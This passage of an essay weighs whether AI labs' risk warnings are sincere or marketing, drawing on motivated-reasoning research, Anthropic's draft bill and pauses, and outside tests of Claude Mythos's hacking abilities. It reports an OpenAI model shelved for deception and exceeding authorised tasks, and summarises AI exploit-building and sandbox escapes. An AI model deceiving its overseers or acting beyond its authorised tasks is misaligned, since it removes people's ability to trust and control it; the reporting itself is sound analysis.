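The legal scholar Dan Kahan puts more weight on group loyalty. In his theory of cultural cognition, people fit their beliefs about disputed risks to the values of their groups. "Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm" (PMRP), an essay on the site of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, defines such reasoning by comparing it with a simple Bayesian model. A Bayesian sets the likelihood ratio by how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false, whereas Kahan's motivated reasoner gives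 evidence more weight when it suits the group's position. This can make sense for the individual, whose opinion of superintelligence has almost no effect on whether anyone builds it but may have a large effect on their friendships.

If Republican leaders endorsed licensing for AI, solution aversion would predict that Republicans go on doubting the warnings because they dislike regulation itself, while cultural cognition would predict that they start to believe the warnings because they follow the party.

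Kahan has also argued that people who reason well can be better at defending their group's beliefs, which would be a problem for anyone relying on experts. *Bayesian or biased?* found little sign of this. Participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, ended up with political beliefs closer to an unbiased Bayesian calculation. But skill at these puzzles is not expertise in AI, and experts may have careers and friendships that depend on what they conclude.

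### How rational people can move apart

Political groups can move further apart in their beliefs without any wishful thinking. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it did not. Both groups became more confident in their original view. Psychologists had long taken such results as evidence of irrationality, but *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that people who follow Bayes' rule can produce the same pattern.

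In one of their examples, Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters crime, and an 80% chance that most experts think it doesn't. Bob thinks there is an 80% chance that it doesn't deter crime, and an 80% chance that most experts think it does. They agree that if the experts are right, 90% of studies will reach the correct answer, and that if the experts are wrong, their bias will make studies equally likely to reach either answer. After reading one study on each side, Alice can attribute the one she disagrees with to researchers' bias, and Bob can do the same with the other. By Bayes' rule, Alice's estimate of the chance that the death penalty deters crime rises from 80% to about 88%, and Bob's falls from 20% to about 12%.

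A lab's warning can have the same effect. Suppose two observers again start with a 20% estimate that the danger is real. They agree that a candid lab would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% if it were not. They also agree that a manipulative lab, which hides real dangers and advertises imaginary ones, would warn 30% of the time if the danger were real and 60% if it were not. If one observer is 90% sure that the lab is candid and the other is 90% sure that it is manipulative, the warning raises the first observer's estimate to about 58% and lowers the second's to about 14%. This can happen even if neither wants a particular answer about AI. But the second observer has to suspect something worse than B did, because a warning from a lab that merely exaggerates would not lower anyone's estimate.

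Jern and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way by giving 417 online participants a medical puzzle with invented diseases. Participants saw how common each disease was, judged which of two classes a patient's disease belonged to, and then saw two conflicting test results. In one version, the result that contradicted their first judgement pointed to a very rare disease, so they should have dismissed it and become more certain of that judgement. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group. Without that question, the most common response was to become less certain. Jern and colleagues call this "qualified support". The experiment shows that some people can reason this way about unfamiliar diseases, but it doesn't show that partisans do so about politics.

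The philosopher Kevin Dorst raises a more general objection. On the standard Bayesian view, people cannot expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction. Before the lab speaks, for example, A sees a 26% chance of a warning, which would raise A's confidence to 69%, and a 74% chance of silence, which would lower it to about 3%. Weighted by those chances, the average is 20%, where A began. Yet people can often predict which way their political opinions will shift, for instance when they join a party or move to a city where most people disagree with them. Dorst concludes in *Rational Polarization* that models like Jern and colleagues' cannot show such predictable polarisation to be rational. He thinks it can still be rational, but only if we give up some standard assumptions.

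### Telling the explanations apart

A survey showing that Republicans and Democrats react differently to an AI warning could not show which of these explanations is right, because they all predict a difference. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree that a successful test has to change people's motives experimentally, and argues that nobody has yet done this cleanly.

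In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) asked people for the median of their beliefs about a factual question, the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A source of uncertain reliability then told them that the true answer was higher or lower than their number. Because they had considered both equally likely, a Bayesian would learn nothing from either message about whether the source was reliable. But participants tended to trust the messages that suited their politics, on topics including immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws. This is good evidence that political motives affect whom people trust, but the study did not cover AI.

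Researchers could adapt the method by asking people how many of 100 hacking tasks a model had completed. If opponents of regulation found a source more trustworthy when it said "fewer", and supporters when it said "more", that would suggest motivated reasoning. A second experiment could keep the warning and the speaker the same and vary only the remedy, as Campbell and Kay did. Participants would first estimate how often the lab raised false alarms, so that researchers could calculate how much a Bayesian with the same trust in the lab would change their beliefs. Trust alone would be a poor explanation for any remaining difference between remedies. No one appears to have published either experiment on AI warnings.

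Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and debate at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The newcomers may have changed their estimates because they had weaker opinions or because they trusted the speakers more. People who choose to attend such an event are also unlikely to be typical. Soares, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has an interest in showing that warnings about AI risk persuade people, although the drop among experts does not obviously serve that interest.

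### A message about a chatbot's politics

Researchers have tested political distrust of AI more carefully when the speaker is a chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT, which had instructions to change their mind without making anything up.

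Before the conversation, one group saw no message and another read a general message that AI systems can be biased. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth read this too, along with true information linking OpenAI's Sam Altman to that party. For example, Democrats read about his $1 million donation to Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans read about his $200,000 donation towards Joe Biden's re-election.

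With no message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. In the fourth group it fell by 0.86 points, so the message weakened persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The shorter message weakened it by 23%. The share of people who abandoned the belief altogether was 34.4% with no message and 22.1% with the strongest one. The general notice about bias made almost no difference, so participants seem to have cared more about whether ChatGPT might be biased against their side than about whether it might be biased in general.

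The transcripts provide some evidence of motivated reasoning. People who saw the strongest message wrote and argued more, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison would have expected less effort from people who had simply dismissed the chatbot. But a rational person who learned that an adviser was biased might also question the adviser more closely. Strong partisans did not react significantly more than weak ones. This is slight evidence against an explanation based on party loyalty, though the experiment was not well suited to detecting small differences between groups.

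Even the strongest message left most of ChatGPT's persuasive effect intact, probably because participants could judge its arguments for themselves. *Just the Facts* (2026) analysed conversations in which AI had tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The people it persuaded mostly credited its facts and reasoning and seldom mentioned its trustworthiness, while those it did not persuade more often brought up a lack of trust. People gave these explanations afterwards, and they may not be their real reasons, since someone who has lost an argument may prefer to blame the other side's honesty.

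These experiments are only indirect evidence about how people judge safety claims. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants discussed economics with a chatbot and could immediately weigh most of what it told them. They could not weigh a lab's account of an unreleased model that way, so a message about the lab's politics might have a larger effect. ChatGPT also had no stake in their views on rent control, whereas OpenAI has billions of dollars at stake in what people think about AI.

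## Do companies gain by warning about their own products?

OpenAI and Anthropic have a large financial stake in what people think of AI, but it isn't obvious which opinion is most profitable for them. A warning may attract investors who want to own something powerful, but it may also frighten customers, voters and legislators. Nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done if it had kept quiet, so the evidence about what it has gained or lost from warning is mostly indirect.

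### Attention, revenue and the share sale

Anthropic's revenue grew roughly ninefold in the ten months to August 2026, while it was warning about its own products. But its models also became far more useful over that period, and Nvidia prospered too while playing down the danger. Sales figures for two equally capable models, only one of which its maker had called dangerous, would be much better evidence.

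The charge that AI companies warn about their products to promote them is best known as "fear-based marketing", a phrase from Sam Altman of OpenAI. Anthropic had unveiled a model so powerful that only a few selected partners could use it, and soon afterwards its CEO, Dario Amodei, repeated his concern that AI would cause a "serious employment crisis". Altman used the phrase to describe this, according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. A product that alarms its maker and that hardly anyone can buy will attract attention. But Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so his remark deserves as much suspicion as Amodei's warning, and he had also warned that AI could cause human extinction. Other accusers have interests too. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated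 did much to spread the idea that safety warnings are a ploy.

Amodei published his call for a slowdown about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. It had just reported two profitable quarters in a row and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. If every lab slowed down equally, the leader could keep its lead and spend less on defending it. But Karpf also notes that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, which would be odd if only Anthropic stood to gain. They may share Amodei's worry or hope to catch up while Anthropic holds back.

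The warnings and the share sale could also have coincided without either causing the other, because rapid progress makes an AI company's shares easier to sell and also makes the danger seem closer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer.

Anthropic planned to caution investors in its prospectus about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026). Reuters called the warning extraordinary, but it is weaker evidence of what the company believes than it seems. The law requires a prospectus to disclose risks, and Amodei and Evan Hubinger had already said publicly that AI might go catastrophically wrong, so leaving the danger out would have been hard to defend in court. Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted the warning whether or not anybody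 at the company believed it. Such language also doesn't impress everyone, and Reece began his comment on it with "Yawn".

### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of doing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

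Independent evaluators would register with the department and check the labs' models. A lab could pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of the House introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the legal think tank LawAI, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode noticed that the draft told the court to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and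 the public, but not to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model, and state legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim found some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research, and found that the two bills treated most state laws in much the same way.

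Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. He also thought the company was reacting to being targeted by a capricious government, which is plausible four months after the dispute over Fable 5. Both explanations could be true, but the second is less cynical, because a company that sincerely fears AI could also fear that officials would use a power to block models against a firm they disliked.

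Anthropic at first defended the draft as containing "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, then said that the damage thresholds came from Californian law, that courts should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model, and that the company would rewrite the section on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that some AI disasters could not be undone, so officials must be able to withdraw a model first and argue about it later.

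On 7 December, Amodei said that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its brief after some congressional offices asked for legislative language, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. If so, the draft reveals little about Amodei's motives. But it also means Anthropic could lobby Congress on the subject he considers most urgent without him reading what the company asked for.

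The draft is the best evidence that commercial interests affect what Anthropic asks for, yet it fits David Sacks's theory badly. A company hoping to shut out competitors would want strict licensing and a strong regulator, and this bill had neither. It looks more like an ordinary large company's attempt to limit what regulators can do to it. The year before, Anthropic had taken a more politically damaging position by lobbying against the proposed ban on state AI laws, which irritated the White House, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). Cimino presents the two positions as consistent, because Anthropic has said since 2024 that only a very strong federal standard should replace state law. Its critics answer that the draft did not set such a standard.

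Sacks can find more support in the argument over open models. In July 2026, after the Chinese open model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a letter asking the government not to restrict open models. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Declining to oppose restrictions is different from asking for them, but Anthropic sells access to closed models and would probably benefit from restrictions on open ones. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute Amodei's claim that exemptions for companies with revenue below $500 million spare them the burden of regulation.

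### Alexander's three arguments

Scott Alexander's essay of 15 October 2026 answers the charges of hype, distraction and regulatory capture together, calling them all "clearly false".

Alexander begins with people who are just as worried but have no stake in the labs. Geoffrey Hinton put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, said he regretted his life's work. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Yann LeCun, who is not worried, runs a $3 billion AI company, which is the reverse of what we would expect if warnings were a way to sell AI. Alexander goes too far in saying that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, since Hinton worked at Google until 2023, though he left to speak out.

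People with no financial ties to the labs may still not have formed their opinions independently. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the warnings are sincere and not "just marketing hype", but adds that practically everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, a largely online movement that has discussed the dangers of superintelligence for many years. If ten people worry because they all read the same few writers, their agreement is little better evidence than one person's opinion. This is a good reason to give their forecasts less weight, though a weaker one for Bengio and the surveyed academics. It doesn't support the claim that the labs made the danger up.

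Alexander also argues that the labs' leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. He reproduces part of a 62-page debate from October 2013 in which Amodei discussed the risk of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Alexander says Amodei did not work in technology at the time. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he worried about many organisations building powerful AI and asked, "Can we make them cooperate as well?"

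Amodei also hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave executives a presentation on avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps by forming a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. According to Hedley, whose account Alexander takes from The New Yorker, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. So Amodei's 2026 proposal for the labs to slow down together resembles one he supported in 2017, four years before Anthropic existed.

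This record would be very hard to explain if Amodei had invented the danger to promote Anthropic. However, a long-held belief does not explain why someone chooses a particular week to voice it, or how forcefully they do so. The record also does not make agreement among Anthropic's staff stronger evidence that the danger is real. When worried people start a lab and recruit others by describing AI as dangerous, researchers who find the idea absurd will mostly work elsewhere. The staff's shared alarm is then partly a result of hiring, even if every one of them is sincere.

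Finally, Alexander thinks that corporate plots of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". Surveys partly support him. Half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew figures cited by Axios, and Gallup found that only 22% of Generation Z were excited. In 2025, local opposition and other obstacles blocked or delayed 48 American data-centre projects worth more than $150 billion. AI companies therefore have little obvious reason to make people more afraid, although much of the hostility to data centres is about electricity, water and land rather than extinction.

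The distraction theory looks like an especially poor strategy, because a lab that wanted legislators to leave it alone would be unlikely to choose a message that led Bernie Sanders to propose banning its main project. The sales theory is harder to dismiss, because a warning that hurts the industry can still help one company. Suppose a warning costs AI companies $10 billion in total sales, including $3 billion for Anthropic, which has 30% of the market. If customers worth $4 billion then switch to Anthropic because it seems the most responsible supplier, it gains $1 billion overall. Showing that a strategy would fail also doesn't prove that nobody tried it, since companies sometimes follow foolish strategies.

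### What warnings and caution have cost

Some people have given warnings at their own expense. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Alexander writes that this refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic when he did. These sacrifices are good evidence that both men mean what they say, but weaker evidence about the companies, since the men left because they thought their employers were behaving badly.

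Amodei published his own list of Anthropic's sacrifices in October, in answer to Calvin. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Anthropic first had models of the Mythos class in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also said that rivals sometimes win customers by pointing to Anthropic's strict biological safeguards, which biologists often joke about. Some of this caution was also good business, because a reckless release could have led to lawsuits, but advertising doesn't easily explain turning away paying biologists.

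Amodei's list also includes Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and in response the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. A company that cared only about sales and good relations with Washington would have had strong reasons to agree to those uses. The dispute shows that Anthropic will lose business over a principle, but it doesn't show that the company believes AI could kill everyone, because it concerned what people may do with existing models. As Mowshowitz notes, Amodei himself said that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for every item.

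OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, a month before its planned release, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI lost some sales, but customers do not want a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions, and the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision also earned OpenAI some goodwill. Reece, who puts the risk to humanity at 0%, called it "a good sign".

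### The delayed training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

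Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that studies how quickly AI might improve, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

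The forecasters estimated the benefit to the world, but the strength of the signal depends on the cost to Anthropic. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue of $65 billion a year by a fifth. Releasing it six weeks late would cost about $1.5 billion, even if competitors carried on and dangerous capabilities arrived at almost the same time. A delay can therefore cost the company a lot while barely helping anyone else. Anthropic's delay might also have cost it little, since outsiders cannot tell whether it would have been ready to start in November, and protecting the weights from thieves is in its own interest anyway.

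Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading that day. This deserves little weight, because the shares had recently risen by a similar amount without the essay. The figures imply that they had closed at about $91.50 before it was published, after dipping below $83 the week before. Still, the rise shows that an announcement of caution need not frighten investors, which slightly supports the sales theory.

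Amodei also wants a law requiring labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days, as an experiment. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) wrote that the offer of 14 days nearly left him speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

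*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a much larger sacrifice than Anthropic's 14-day promise. Labs would spend at most 15% of their computing power on making models more capable, which Larsen and Dean estimate would gain about a year. Anthropic's refusal to do something similar alone does not prove it insincere, because a lab that feared careless rivals would not want to fall far behind them. But a lab that wanted a reputation for caution with little sacrifice would also choose 14 days, so the promise is weak evidence of which kind of lab Anthropic is.

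### Which versions of the charge survive

Amodei's record from 2013 and the warnings of people with nothing to sell contradict the claim that the labs invented the danger to sell AI. It is more plausible that the labs exaggerate a danger they believe in, since sincere people also exaggerate. But according to Nate Soares, Amodei avoided Anderson Cooper's question about extinction two months before the share sale, though the question gave him an excellent chance to discuss the subject if he thought it would help the share price.

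A weaker version of the regulatory capture charge remains plausible. Anthropic's position on open models would suit its business, and its exemptions may protect small firms less than it says, but the bill it drafted would have made the regulator weaker. There is better evidence for the more ordinary charge that Anthropic asks for less regulation, and does less on its own, than its warnings seem to require. The draft bill and the 14-day wait both fit this charge, although Anthropic has acted against its own interests in other cases.

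Richard Seymour argues that investors and recruits are drawn to people who sincerely believe they are building something momentous. His version holds up almost entirely, because it doesn't require anyone to conspire or lie and is compatible with every sacrifice on Amodei's list. That also makes it hard to test, because a company that was right about AI would attract investors and worried staff too.

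## Claude Mythos: a capability claim tested apart from its motive

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Many people called the announcement marketing. But outsiders could check the claim, unlike a forecast about superintelligence. Within weeks, a British government institute, several security companies and the lead developer of a widely used program had published results.

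### What Anthropic claimed

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use to crash it, steal data or take over a computer. An exploit is a working method for doing so. Finding vulnerabilities and building exploits are different skills, and an attacker needs both.

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of its scheme for sharing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities", and that Mythos Preview was a leap beyond earlier models. It said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, with at least some in each of the leading operating systems and browsers. Anthropic also predicted that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security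 "could be severe".

It described three findings in some detail. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The third was a set of flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, that the model combined to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Developers had fixed all of these flaws before the announcement.

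Outsiders could not inspect most of the rest. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* put the undisclosed share of the findings at over 99%. For many of these, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recalculate the code to check that the text has not changed since April. A match proves that Anthropic had written the document by then, but not that the flaw it describes is real or serious.

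Project Glasswing gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that protect open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay up to $125 per million tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes). The scheme gave defenders time to repair their software before attackers had a similar model, and also let some of the world's largest companies try an expensive product for free.

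### Judgements of the claim and of the motive

David Sacks judged the motive and the danger separately. He said, much as he had in 2025, that Anthropic had a pattern of using fear in its marketing, but he granted that the cyber threat might be real. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who hosts a podcast with Sacks, thought the announcement was mostly theatre but worth acting on. Kemba Walden, a former acting national cyber director of the United States, considered the threat serious.

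Sacks had less reason to resist this warning than one about superintelligence, because Anthropic's immediate remedy was for companies to repair their software, which required no licences or new regulator. Solution aversion would predict his reaction, although he may simply have found hacking a more believable danger than extinction.

Yann LeCun dismissed the claim: "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion". NewsX described him as Meta's chief AI scientist, but he had confirmed in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, as Fortune (2025) reported. By April 2026 he was a professor at New York University and executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, according to Brown University (2026). He had put significant capital behind AMI Labs' alternative to large language models, according to Capacity's *Don't listen to CEOs*, and the start-up planned a partnership with Meta, a competitor of Anthropic.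 LeCun therefore stood to gain if investors thought language models were overrated. But his charge of self-delusion implies that Anthropic believed what it said, so he was not accusing the company of a cynical sales pitch.

Gary Marcus criticised both the claim and the motive. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he said that a test behind the most alarming coverage was easier than a real attack because Anthropic had turned off sandboxing, a protection that confines a program. He also argued that open models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. He felt "to a certain degree" that "we were played", but thought the demonstration proved that governments and engineers needed to prepare.

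The sandboxing objection is right about that test, but Anthropic also reported attacks that broke out of a browser's sandbox. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Cal Newport supported the charge of incremental progress by comparing results on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, where Mythos scored 83.1% and Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 66.6%. He called this solid progress rather than a "nightmarish leap".

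Put another way, the same scores mean that the failure rate halved, from 33.4% to 16.9%. More importantly, in the benchmark, CyberGym, a model gets a description of a known flaw and has to make the program crash. It doesn't test whether the model can find flaws by itself or take control of a machine. By June, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, also suspected that the best models had more or less reached the benchmark's ceiling. When two models both score near the ceiling, the benchmark can hide a large difference between them.

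The security expert Bruce Schneier raised more detailed doubts in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay he wrote with David Lie. They complained that Anthropic had shown "a highlight reel" without revealing how often the model raised false alarms. Anthropic had reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time, but that figure does not show how many of the model's unfiltered reports were wrong. Schneier and Lie also expected Mythos to do worse on software unlike its training data, such as the code in medical devices and industrial controls, unless an attacker with expert knowledge was guiding it.

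Schneier and Lie did not think these doubts counted against Anthropic's sincerity. They wrote that "None of this is an indictment of Anthropic" and called the decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness". Schneier was harsher in a video interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, where he said that many smaller models were just as capable. Both positions led him to distrust private control of the technology. In the essay, he and Lie asked for independent audits, mandatory disclosure of performance figures and funded access for academic researchers.

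A shared dislike of regulation cannot explain why these critics all doubted Mythos. Marcus and Schneier wanted stronger public oversight, whereas LeCun objected in June when the government stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's models, comparing the move to banning the printing press (TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026)). But the critics did share a source, the security company AISLE. LeCun's remark was a reply to an AISLE post, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on an internet forum, found that Schneier, Marcus and Newport had all quoted the same AISLE test. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than four separate investigations would have been.

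### Attempts to reproduce the findings

AISLE sells an AI system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities, so it had an interest in showing that customers did not need Mythos. But it published its prompts and the models' full answers, which lets readers check the results without trusting the company.

Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how AISLE isolated the code behind flaws that Anthropic had publicised and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open. For a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, the models received only the faulty function and an explanation of what the function did. All eight found the flaw. The smallest used only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One of the eight models gave the full explanation, another gave most of it, and one classified the code as secure.

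AISLE had pointed the models to the right code, and finding that code is a large part of the work in a program with hundreds of thousands of files. Fort acknowledged this and wrote that the experiments did not show that open models could find and exploit the FreeBSD flaw on their own.

A reader, Chase Brower, then gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. AISLE responded two days after the Mythos announcement by running six models three times on each version of the code. The models flagged the faulty code in all 18 runs but also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18, and only one model was right every time.

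Together, the six models were therefore only 1.5 times as likely to report a flaw when it was present as when it was absent. If that false-alarm rate held across a program with 10 faulty functions and 10,000 sound ones, the models would find all 10 faults and raise more than 6,600 false alarms. The real rate would probably be lower, because repaired code looks more like faulty code than most code does. Still, the example supports Schneier's complaint that a list of successes means little without the number of false alarms. That complaint applies to AISLE's models as much as to Anthropic's.

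Another security company, Semgrep, tested models without the pointer. For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the whole file containing the FreeBSD or OpenBSD flaw, and ran each model eight times on each file. The models named the right function as their main finding in only three of the 80 runs, and never with a complete explanation. When Semgrep showed the three leading American models just the FreeBSD function, they recognised the problem in all 24 runs. Semgrep has an interest too, since it sells tools that narrow down the code to examine, but it published its results run by run.

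A model that fails a task eight times may still be able to do it. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts would fail eight times in a row 43% of the time, but a company that paid for a hundred attempts would very probably get at least one success. The older models might therefore have found many of these flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them.

AISLE later provided some evidence for this. In *System Over Model*, it described a program that used small models to search an entire codebase without anyone selecting which code to check. The program repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw and found new bugs that FreeBSD's developers confirmed. In *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort compared public records and counted three officially recorded FreeBSD vulnerabilities each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle. The count is small, and Fort had an interest in the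 comparison, but it suggests that a well-designed system can make up for a weaker model at finding flaws.

Nobody in these experiments reproduced Anthropic's exploits. AISLE's models could discuss how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, and some proposed plausible approaches, but none found Mythos's method and nobody tested those approaches. According to Schneier and Lie, Mythos turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship produced two.

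### The British government's tests

The AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos Preview after Anthropic gave it access. The institute sells nothing and had been testing AI models' cyber abilities since 2023.

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute reported on two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025. The other test, "The Last Ones", simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with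 16 for Opus 4.6.

The simulated company was an easy target because it had no staff watching for intruders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involved industrial equipment.

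A month later the institute tested a newer version, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts, chance alone could explain the rise from three to six on "The Last Ones", but no model had completed "Cooling Tower" before.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains why the two results differed. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview and then a much stronger one, which it gave to the Glasswing partners on 7 April. Some of the first published comparisons used the early version, which was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. People who said that Mythos was nothing special therefore had evidence, but it was about a weaker model than the one Anthropic was withholding.

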